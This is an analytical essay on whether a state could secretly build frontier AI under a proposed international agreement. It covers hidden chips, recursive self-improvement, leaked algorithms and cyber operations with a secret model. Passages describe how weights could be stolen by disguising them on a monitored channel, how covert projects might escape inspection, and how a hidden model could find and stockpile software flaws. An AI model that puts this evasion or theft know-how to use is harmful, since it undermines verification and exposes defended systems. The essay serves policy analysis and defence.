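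Smuggling gives some evidence of how many chips can go missing under weaker controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. That is more than the scenario's covert project has, so half a million hidden chips is plausible. But smuggled chips can go to many companies, and nobody has to hide them from inspectors inside China. Some of the smuggling was also noticed, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 of the chips, although too late to stop them from arriving.

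A hidden stock also loses value if the state can't replenish it. IFP found that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Older chips can run a finished model for longer, but they eventually fail. One critic of Plan A, who believed that most chips last about five years, asked how a covert project could survive without new ones. If that lifespan is right, a project with no new chips would lose most of its compute well before the decade was over. Plan A also allows the declared stock to keep growing, so the hidden share would shrink even if every hidden chip kept working.

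### What the rivals are running

The strategic value of hidden chips depends on how much computing everyone else is allowed to use. In an online discussion of Plan A, one participant proposed a harsher agreement under which governments would destroy much of the existing stock of AI chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines those factories need. Someone evidently from the AI Futures Project, since the reply mentions the team's own model of covert sites, replied that this was possibly as good as Plan A or better. But the writer warned that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage" under Plan A, might do so after the dismantling. By 2040, the hidden project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had learned to live without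 advanced computing. The writer did not think the answer was obvious either way.

The hidden model's 100,000 chips are 0.05% of the scenario's 200 million. If the models are equally good, rivals and their companies can run 2,000 copies for each hidden one. A better hidden model makes up for some of this. Suppose it succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten and the permitted model in one out of a thousand. With 2,000 times as many attempts, the permitted models still produce 20 times as many successes. But if the permitted model never succeeds, adding chips won't help. Plan A is meant to avoid that situation by letting both countries raise the permitted level of capability together and giving everyone access to the resulting models. An agreement that froze permitted models for decades would make it more likely that a hidden model could do things no permitted one could.

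The ratio of 2,000 to one probably exaggerates the rivals' advantage. Most of the 200 million chips would be in use for research or serving customers, and some would be in the violating state itself. A rival government would have to requisition chips before it could use them for defence, and it has no reason to do so until it learns that the hidden model exists. The secret project can use all its chips for the state from the first day.

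The proponent of dismantling also argued that a world that had destroyed its chip factories would be safer than one under Plan A. In the former, a covert project would still need to build robots, weapons and more chips before it could dominate anyone, and this would be conspicuous. The proponent put the chance that espionage would uncover the project at over 70%, and expected bombing to follow. Under Plan A, the world would already be full of data centres, robots and drones. A state with a better secret model could use it to plan the seizure of a few percent of the declared chips, then run the model on those. This seems a serious objection to judging the danger by the number of hidden chips, because weights are easy to copy and a small hidden stock may be enough to develop a model that later runs on a very large declared one.

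Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a related criticism of Plan A, under which companies have to publish new algorithms and the authorities then decide which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden techniques almost at once, on computing power the agreement had let it accumulate. It might need to hide only what it had started running on its chips, not the chips themselves. Plan A's defence is to leave each side able to destroy the other's data centres, which works only if each side can detect a breach in time to respond.

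## Using a hidden model to build better models

A state that can't hide more chips might still get more out of the chips it has by using its hidden model to design a better model. If the better model then helps design an even better one, a small secret lead could grow into a decisive advantage. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Its extreme form is an intelligence explosion, in which capability rises far above the human level in a short time.

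The case for expecting a covert project (a secret programme on undeclared chips) to get that far has four premises:

1. The hidden model can do most of the work of AI research.
2. Its improvements compound without many more chips.
3. The state can train the successor models on hidden hardware.
4. All this happens before rivals find out or catch up.

If all four conditions hold, the state could start with a model no better than its rivals' and end up far ahead of them. If the gains don't compound, it would have a useful research assistant and a somewhat better model each year.

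### How much AI research AI can do

Coding is the part of AI development that models have automated most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. According to company figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, also self-reported.

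Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index would be too high if they overstated AI's part in projects, though a constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise. But leading a quarter of the work doesn't by itself make research much faster. If the index measured shares of working time and Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

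Anthropic also asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The speed-up has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive versions of Claude. This task suits AI unusually well because the result is easy to measure and the model can immediately try again. Cunningham and colleagues explain why such a gain may do little to reduce the total cost of training. If training depends on two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. For example, if each process starts at half the cost, making one of them 52 times cheaper cuts the total by just under half. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

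These calculations are consistent with the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. The card reports no sustained twofold acceleration in the overall pace of progress. This is again the company's own assessment, but the pace of progress matters more to a covert project than lines of code.

OpenAI's claims need similar care. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

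A harder test is whether a model can produce a worthwhile result on an open research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for chips and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

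The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They had other AI tools review their drafts dozens of times, never got a recommendation to accept, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

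Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. There is some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

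A covert project could employ people for the work the agents did badly, such as choosing questions and abandoning dead ends. This work probably takes a small share of the hours in a research programme, so the project might not need many people, but their judgement would then limit how fast the rest of the research moved. A model can plausibly already do most of AI research by volume, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it can do so without people to make these judgements.

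### When improvement feeds on itself

Better models can do more research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Gains compound only if the models improve faster than the problems get harder. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps progress speeding up without more staff or chips. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips would need this for its progress to keep speeding up.

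Their condition uses algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much training compute to reach the same capability. It also uses research effort, which combines human researchers, copies of the model and chips for experiments. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

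Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

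Each point has so far raised engineers' productivity by an estimated 9% or so. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the estimate assumes that Claude's help was worth almost nothing then and makes engineers four times as productive now (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

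This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Their main case uses an estimate of threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If research effort still triples, using tenfold in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. Using another estimate, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithms aren't improving faster, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher.

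The present pace of progress doesn't settle whether improvements compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can exceed 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast for other reasons when the number is below 1. The absence of a sustained doubling at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence against compounding than it first appears. A state running a covert project might not know whether its own improvements were compounding until it had trained several generations of models.

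A feedback loop below the threshold still helps, but much less than one at the threshold. Suppose a project starts by tripling its efficiency each year, never adds chips or staff, and finds that each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard. If its models don't help with research, it will be about 12 times as efficient after ten years. If they help as much as the 9% estimate implies, which is 56% of what the threshold requires, it will be about 56 times as efficient. If they help exactly as much as the threshold requires, progress never slows and it will be about 59,000 times as efficient. How strongly gains compound therefore matters enormously to a covert project, and current estimates put the real value close to the threshold.

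Companies that sell their AI models have a second feedback loop besides this one. In a version of the model that includes economic feedback, better AI models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data to improve them further. A covert project earns no revenue, and even with unlimited government money, it can't buy chips openly.

### Whether scarce experiments cap the gain

An idea for training a better model is of little use until someone tests it, and tests use chips. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. A covert project might therefore have the equivalent of a million researchers but too few chips to test most of their ideas.

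This matters more if extra thought can replace experiments. Researchers with more time might choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, or work out the answer without any. The table assumes that research labour is initially a third of spending, close to an estimate for model training that Cunningham and colleagues cite. It then multiplies the labour while keeping the chips for experiments the same.

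| How easily thought replaces experiments | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity of substitution 2) | 3.0 times | 126 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

In the bottom row, a state could run a thousand times as many researchers and get only 50% more research done, whereas in the top row the hidden model might transform its research programme without any extra chips.

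Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that limited computing power and long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion but needn't prevent it. They accept that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel and that training each new generation could take months. But better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can do more of each as research advances. They conclude that the first systems able to automate AI development fully might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

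The best evidence on the other side comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Many improvements are therefore worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times greater, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless the developer also gets more compute.

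Eth and Davidson's workaround relies on small experiments, which help only if their results still apply when the developer trains a large model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the size of the gain changes with scale. The workaround could still work, because researchers may be able to predict from small experiments which ideas will help a large model, and a better model may be better at predicting this. But the finding makes Eth and Davidson's forecast of months look optimistic for a project that can't add compute.

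Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well labour and experimental compute replace each other, by looking at how developers responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because it's unclear whether larger models need proportionally larger experiments. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Until a developer publishes results from a study like this, outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

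### Training successors in hiding

Better algorithms don't strengthen a state until it trains a model with them, and training is harder to hide than running a finished model. A covert project also has to divide its chips among training, experiments, copies of the model doing research, and intelligence work in the meantime. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a project that followed OpenAI's 2024 proportions would have at most 50,000 for final training runs.

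Training time also limits how quickly the state can progress. If it needs five generations to get from its first model to a decisive one, and each takes four months to train, training alone will take 20 months. The state could use algorithmic gains to shorten the runs, but the resulting models would be less capable than if it had kept the runs at full length.

A state that could secretly train the first forbidden model can presumably still train another of similar cost, and the second will be better if the algorithms have improved. It is more doubtful that the state could train a long series of successors fast enough.

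### Ten years for one year of work

Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects a covert project under Plan A to need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. One reader worked out that in the scenario's branch about a covert project with 500,000 chips, superintelligence would arrive around 2044, about 14 years after the agreement takes full effect.

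A reader was baffled that a covert project would take more than ten years to do what seems to be about one year of work, especially when the plan makes nearly all new algorithms public. In another branch, where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause seems to begin. The reply in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan was that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has far less of it, with only one chip for every 200 used openly for AI research.

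If anything, 14 years looks short on these numbers. If research speed were proportional to chips, the project would need 200 years to do one year of open work. Fourteen is about the square root of 200, so the estimate roughly matches the assumption that a project with four times the chips goes twice as fast. The AI Futures Project used a more detailed model, so this is only a check on its result, but it shows how much depends on the number of chips. By the same rule, a project with 1.5 million chips would need about eight years, and one with 2.8 million about six. If chips matter less than this, as Eth and Davidson's argument suggests, the time could be shorter still.

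The starting point matters at least as much, because a state that signs the agreement later starts its secret work with a model that is better at research. One of the plan's defenders conceded that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had automated coding, and said that the scenario has it begin about a year before that.

Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of Plan A, say that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. But it may not have to, because the plan holds the open models at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s until around 2040. A covert project that reached that level would have no reason to stop there. The AI Futures Project answers that by 2040, better lie detectors and new ways of auditing AI would make governments very confident that no such project existed. The safety margin after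 2040 therefore relies on technology that would have to be invented and deployed during the agreement.

In the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, and wouldn't be worth attempting, according to a passage a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and remain quite uncertain, so this is a judgement for one particular scenario.

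A secret project can fail by being discovered or by being too slow, and the consequences are very different. Suppose it has a 30% chance of staying hidden and, if it does, a 30% chance of being fast enough. It then succeeds 9% of the time. In another 21% of cases it stays hidden but is too slow. The state then loses the use of some chips and staff, but the agreement remains intact. A government might accept such low odds of success if it was confident of staying hidden, but not if it expected to be caught. Even a project that overtook its rivals could eventually lose if they restarted with far more chips, as in Gan's model.

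If China mainly wanted to slow America down, it would have a good reason to obey the agreement. Signing is what slows America, and a covert project adds a small chance of victory and a much larger chance that the United States finds out and goes back to full speed. This answers one reader's objection that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so that China would win by signing and running a covert project whatever came of it.

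### When everyone else publishes the algorithms

A covert project's shortage of chips protects its rivals less if the project can copy their algorithms. Under Plan A, the public could see nearly all frontier AI research, including code and experiments, while model weights and some data would stay inside guarded data centres. In *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the AI Futures Project explains that it expects algorithms to leak to covert projects, but worries more that governments will regulate AI badly if only a few officials and company employees know what is going on.

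The project guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency. That would fall to 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary and released only filtered reports, and to 14% if nobody inside could leave or communicate with the outside. The project's members say they aren't security experts. Much of what wouldn't leak is progress in building large datasets, which is harder to copy than an idea.

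The table is for a project with one chip for every 200 used openly. It shows how long it would take for leaked algorithms to let the project's chips do as much as the open programmes' chips did at the start, assuming that the project makes no discoveries of its own and keeps the same number of chips.

| Share of progress that leaks | Open algorithms improve threefold a year | Open algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year |
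|---|---|---|
| 67% | 7 years | 20 years |
| 47% | 10 years | 28 years |
| 14% | 34 years | 93 years |

If algorithms kept improving at the recent threefold pace, full transparency would let the covert project make up for its disadvantage in chips, relative to where the open programmes began, in less than the decade it supposedly needs. Slowing algorithmic progress by half or more does more to prevent this than filtering what researchers release. That supports the AI Futures Project's main defence of improving open models mostly by adding chips and stopping companies from developing many new algorithms. Regulators might find this part of the plan the hardest to enforce, since they would have to recognise a dangerous idea before its inventors published it.

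The table probably overstates the danger if many algorithms work well only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. One participant in the discussion of Plan A estimated that about 90% of progress depends on scale, but gave no evidence. On the other hand, the covert project would add its own research to whatever it copied, and its hidden model could combine published ideas that the agreement prohibits others from using.

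Stealing a finished model would save the project even more work. To prevent this, the transparency plan limits the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. A thief who could use the whole channel would still get a two-terabyte model out in 23 days. But everything sent over the channel is public, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. If they could safely use only 1% of the capacity, the theft would take more than six years.

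Another participant proposed the opposite, treating advanced AI research like nuclear secrets. Only researchers with security clearance would have access, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. This might keep a very efficient algorithm from small groups around the world. But, as someone replied, both governments would learn of it, and each could then run superintelligent models without the other knowing. They are also the governments best able to hide a large number of chips.

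## Cyber operations with a model no one else has

A hidden model that can't design its own successor could still be very good at breaking into computers. Cyber operations mostly need knowledge of software flaws and skilled labour to exploit them, rather than factories, test ranges or customers. A model can supply much of that knowledge and labour from a secret data centre.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something a system's owner doesn't want, such as read a protected file. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of it. A flaw the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. A state can buy or download much of the software its rivals use and search it for flaws on its own machines. The search sends nothing to the rivals' networks, so their defenders have nothing to detect. A working exploit,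 unlike a missile design, is ready to use without being manufactured, and copying it is free.

If a state runs its own secret model instead of renting one, nobody outside the state can monitor how it uses the model or cut off its access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The account comes from Anthropic, which could see the group's activity because the model ran on its service.

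Besides finding flaws, the operators have to get a foothold in the network, move around without setting off alarms, and work out which machines matter. A model may do much of this too, but that means sending traffic through the target's network, where a defender might notice it.

### Spying, preparing and attacking

Espionage can continue for a long time because the victim loses nothing it can see. In March 2020 Russian intelligence began distributing its own code inside updates to network software from SolarWinds, an American company. The spies read emails at several US government departments before a security firm noticed in December, and they kept what they had read after losing access. Most intruders are discovered much sooner. Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, put the median time to discovery at 11 days for 2024, down from 416 days in 2011, although its cases include ransomware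 gangs, which lower the median because they announce themselves. Espionage mainly helps a government make better decisions, for example by showing it how much a rival will concede in a negotiation.

A state that broke widely used encryption might not need to enter a network. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies said that American AI developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies didn't name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions one discovery by Anthropic, a method that quantum computers could use even against encryption designed to resist them. That threat is still largely hypothetical, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, warned that adversaries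 are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Unlike these companies, a state with a hidden model would probably keep such a method secret and apply it to years of recorded messages, and the victims would have no intrusion to discover.

In the second kind of operation, a state enters a network before a crisis and waits. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to China, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Such access can be worth far more than stolen documents if it lets a state cut power to ports and bases at the start of a war. But the state gradually loses it as owners replace machines and change passwords. Paul Nitze's argument about untested Soviet missiles applies better to these attacks than to the model itself. A state can test an exploit on its own copy of a program, but it can't rehearse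 switching off a rival's grid without revealing its access, so its commanders can't be sure the attack will work.

Victims notice open disruption immediately, although they may not learn who caused it or that a model was involved. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. Sabotage can stay hidden longer if it looks like an accident. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, stayed hidden this way for months or longer. Disruption gives a state the most power in the short run, but it also uses up the access and software flaws that made it possible.

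### What Mythos Preview could do

The best public evidence on an unreleased model's cyber abilities comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

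AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching those systems, so the result doesn't show how well it could attack them.

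In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported results for a newer version of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. AISI concluded that a large gain in capability doesn't always need a new model. Under an arms agreement, an inspector who tests a declared model in April may therefore know rather little about the version its owner is running in May.

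The simulations were easier than real attacks. The networks were small, and AISI gave the model access to them at the start. They had no active defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The lack of a penalty for triggering alerts matters most for a secret model, because spying and sabotage both require going unnoticed. A model that gets detected when it takes over a network would be useful only for open disruption.

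AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that results were still improving at that limit. The 100,000 hidden H100s in the earlier example could generate that many tokens in four seconds, which is enough for 21,600 attempts a day. A state that only wanted to attack networks like these would therefore run out of worthwhile targets, and of people to decide what to do with the access, before it ran out of computing capacity.

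Mythos Preview's lead over other models is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models develop exploits for known flaws. The version that selected organisations received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend on these benchmarks (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found no clear lead in discovering flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and companies had started spending much more on the search.

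The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability that those tools had missed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its claims.

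In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The framework's 2025 version defined a Critical model as one that could, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI couldn't test these abilities on undefended networks. But the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own model and sets a threshold for precautions, so it doesn't establish how often an attack on a particular government would succeed.

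### What intelligence agencies did with a closed model

The NSA seems to have used Mythos Preview almost from the start. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources for this on 19 April, twelve days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had given access to around 40 organisations and named only 12. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, officials later told Bloomberg that the NSA was testing the model on Microsoft software and that its speed had impressed them. Flaws in Microsoft's products make American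 networks vulnerable but can also give the NSA access to foreign ones, and the officials didn't say what the agency would do with its findings.

In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official made a weaker claim in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The official's account fits the AISI results better, but even a list of flaws in classified systems would be extremely valuable to a foreign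 state.

There is less evidence of offensive use. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. A person close to the arrangement expected Mythos to help the agency break into Chinese and Iranian networks, among others. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which relays the report, notes that it was unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the arrangement.

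Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, had no access to the model. CISA helps protect banks and power plants, and it had lost more than a third of its staff. An even more secretive programme would probably also leave civilian defenders without access, since every civilian agency that received the model would add people who could leak its existence.

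The US government has since tried to see new models earlier. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. RUSI points out that a classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, and that the government gets them before any other trusted partner. In August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Early access is meant for testing, but an agency that finds flaws in foreign software during those weeks could keep them secret. A state might therefore get some of the benefit of a secret model from one that a company intends to release.

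### Tens of thousands of findings, a few hundred fixes

Anthropic (2026) started Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The web company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. ProPublica reported that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May as the company rushed to fix the vulnerabilities the model was finding.

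Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these serious ones and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them by then. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

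Fixing remained slow over the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch, while the company's dashboard listed 421. The higher figure is less than 2% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had claimed by then. The ledger may be incomplete, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that software maintainers rated 51.3% of the flaws high or critical, while Claude rated 91.5% that way.

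A state with the same model could have produced much the same list of flaws and kept it secret. It would also avoid the slowest part of Glasswing, in which defenders have to confirm each flaw, report it, wait for a volunteer to repair the code and then persuade users to install the update. An attacker needs only a few flaws that work and can discard every doubtful finding.

### How long a flaw stays secret

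Before AI models could search for flaws on this scale, zero-days often lasted for years. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private group of researchers. The exploits and the flaws behind them survived 6.9 years on average after first discovery. In a typical stockpile, outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated from a different sample of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities that 15–20% are rediscovered each year.

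The table starts with 1,000 secret flaws and shows how many remain at these rates and at a hypothetical 50%. The last column covers an operation that needs four flaws at once, assuming that others find each flaw independently.

| Share others find each year | Left after one year | Left after three years | Chance that all four flaws survive a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 943 | 839 | 79% |
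| 20% (top of the range in *Taking Stock*) | 800 | 512 | 41% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 500 | 125 | 6% |

Evidence from 2026 suggests that software flaws are staying secret for less time. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of the bugs had survived for years in heavily tested software. Garrity lists 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Epoch also relays a claim by the security startup AISLE that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, a state can't count on keeping a flaw secret just because its model is the strongest.

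A more direct case comes from Poland, where the national cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in software for MikroTik routers. The maker's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed. This account comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which promotes the company's own product, but the case shows how defenders with a good model can deprive an attacker of flaws it is already using.

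None of this establishes a new average lifetime. An older flaw also remains useful after discovery if the victim is slow to install the fix. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos make this delay more dangerous because they reduce the time and cost of turning a known flaw into an exploit. A violating state could therefore use its rivals' own fixes to attack anyone who hadn't installed them yet.

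A hidden model can also replace the flaws that others find. If it discovers N new flaws a year and the state loses a share h of its stock each year, the stock eventually settles at

stock = N / h

A state that makes 1,000 discoveries a year would still have a stock of 2,000 if it lost half of them each year. At RAND's 5.7% loss rate, the stock would approach 17,500, though only after decades. Faster rediscovery hurts a state that depends on a few old exploits much more than one that can keep finding new ones. It also makes prepared positions harder to maintain, since operators must return to the network more often and risk exposure each time.

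### When the rules keep defenders weaker

The American strategy after Mythos was to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries acquired a similar model. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, by former Pentagon cyber planner Ferren, cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's. Ferren argues for giving as many defenders as possible the best tools in that time, even if some attackers get them too. He was writing after Washington's restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading systems.

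In an ordinary race, a state with the best cyber model can expect defenders to have a comparable one within about a year. An agreement that freezes permitted models removes this deadline. Flaws that no permitted model can find would stay secret and unfixed for as long as the agreement lasted, unless human researchers found them or someone rewrote the code.

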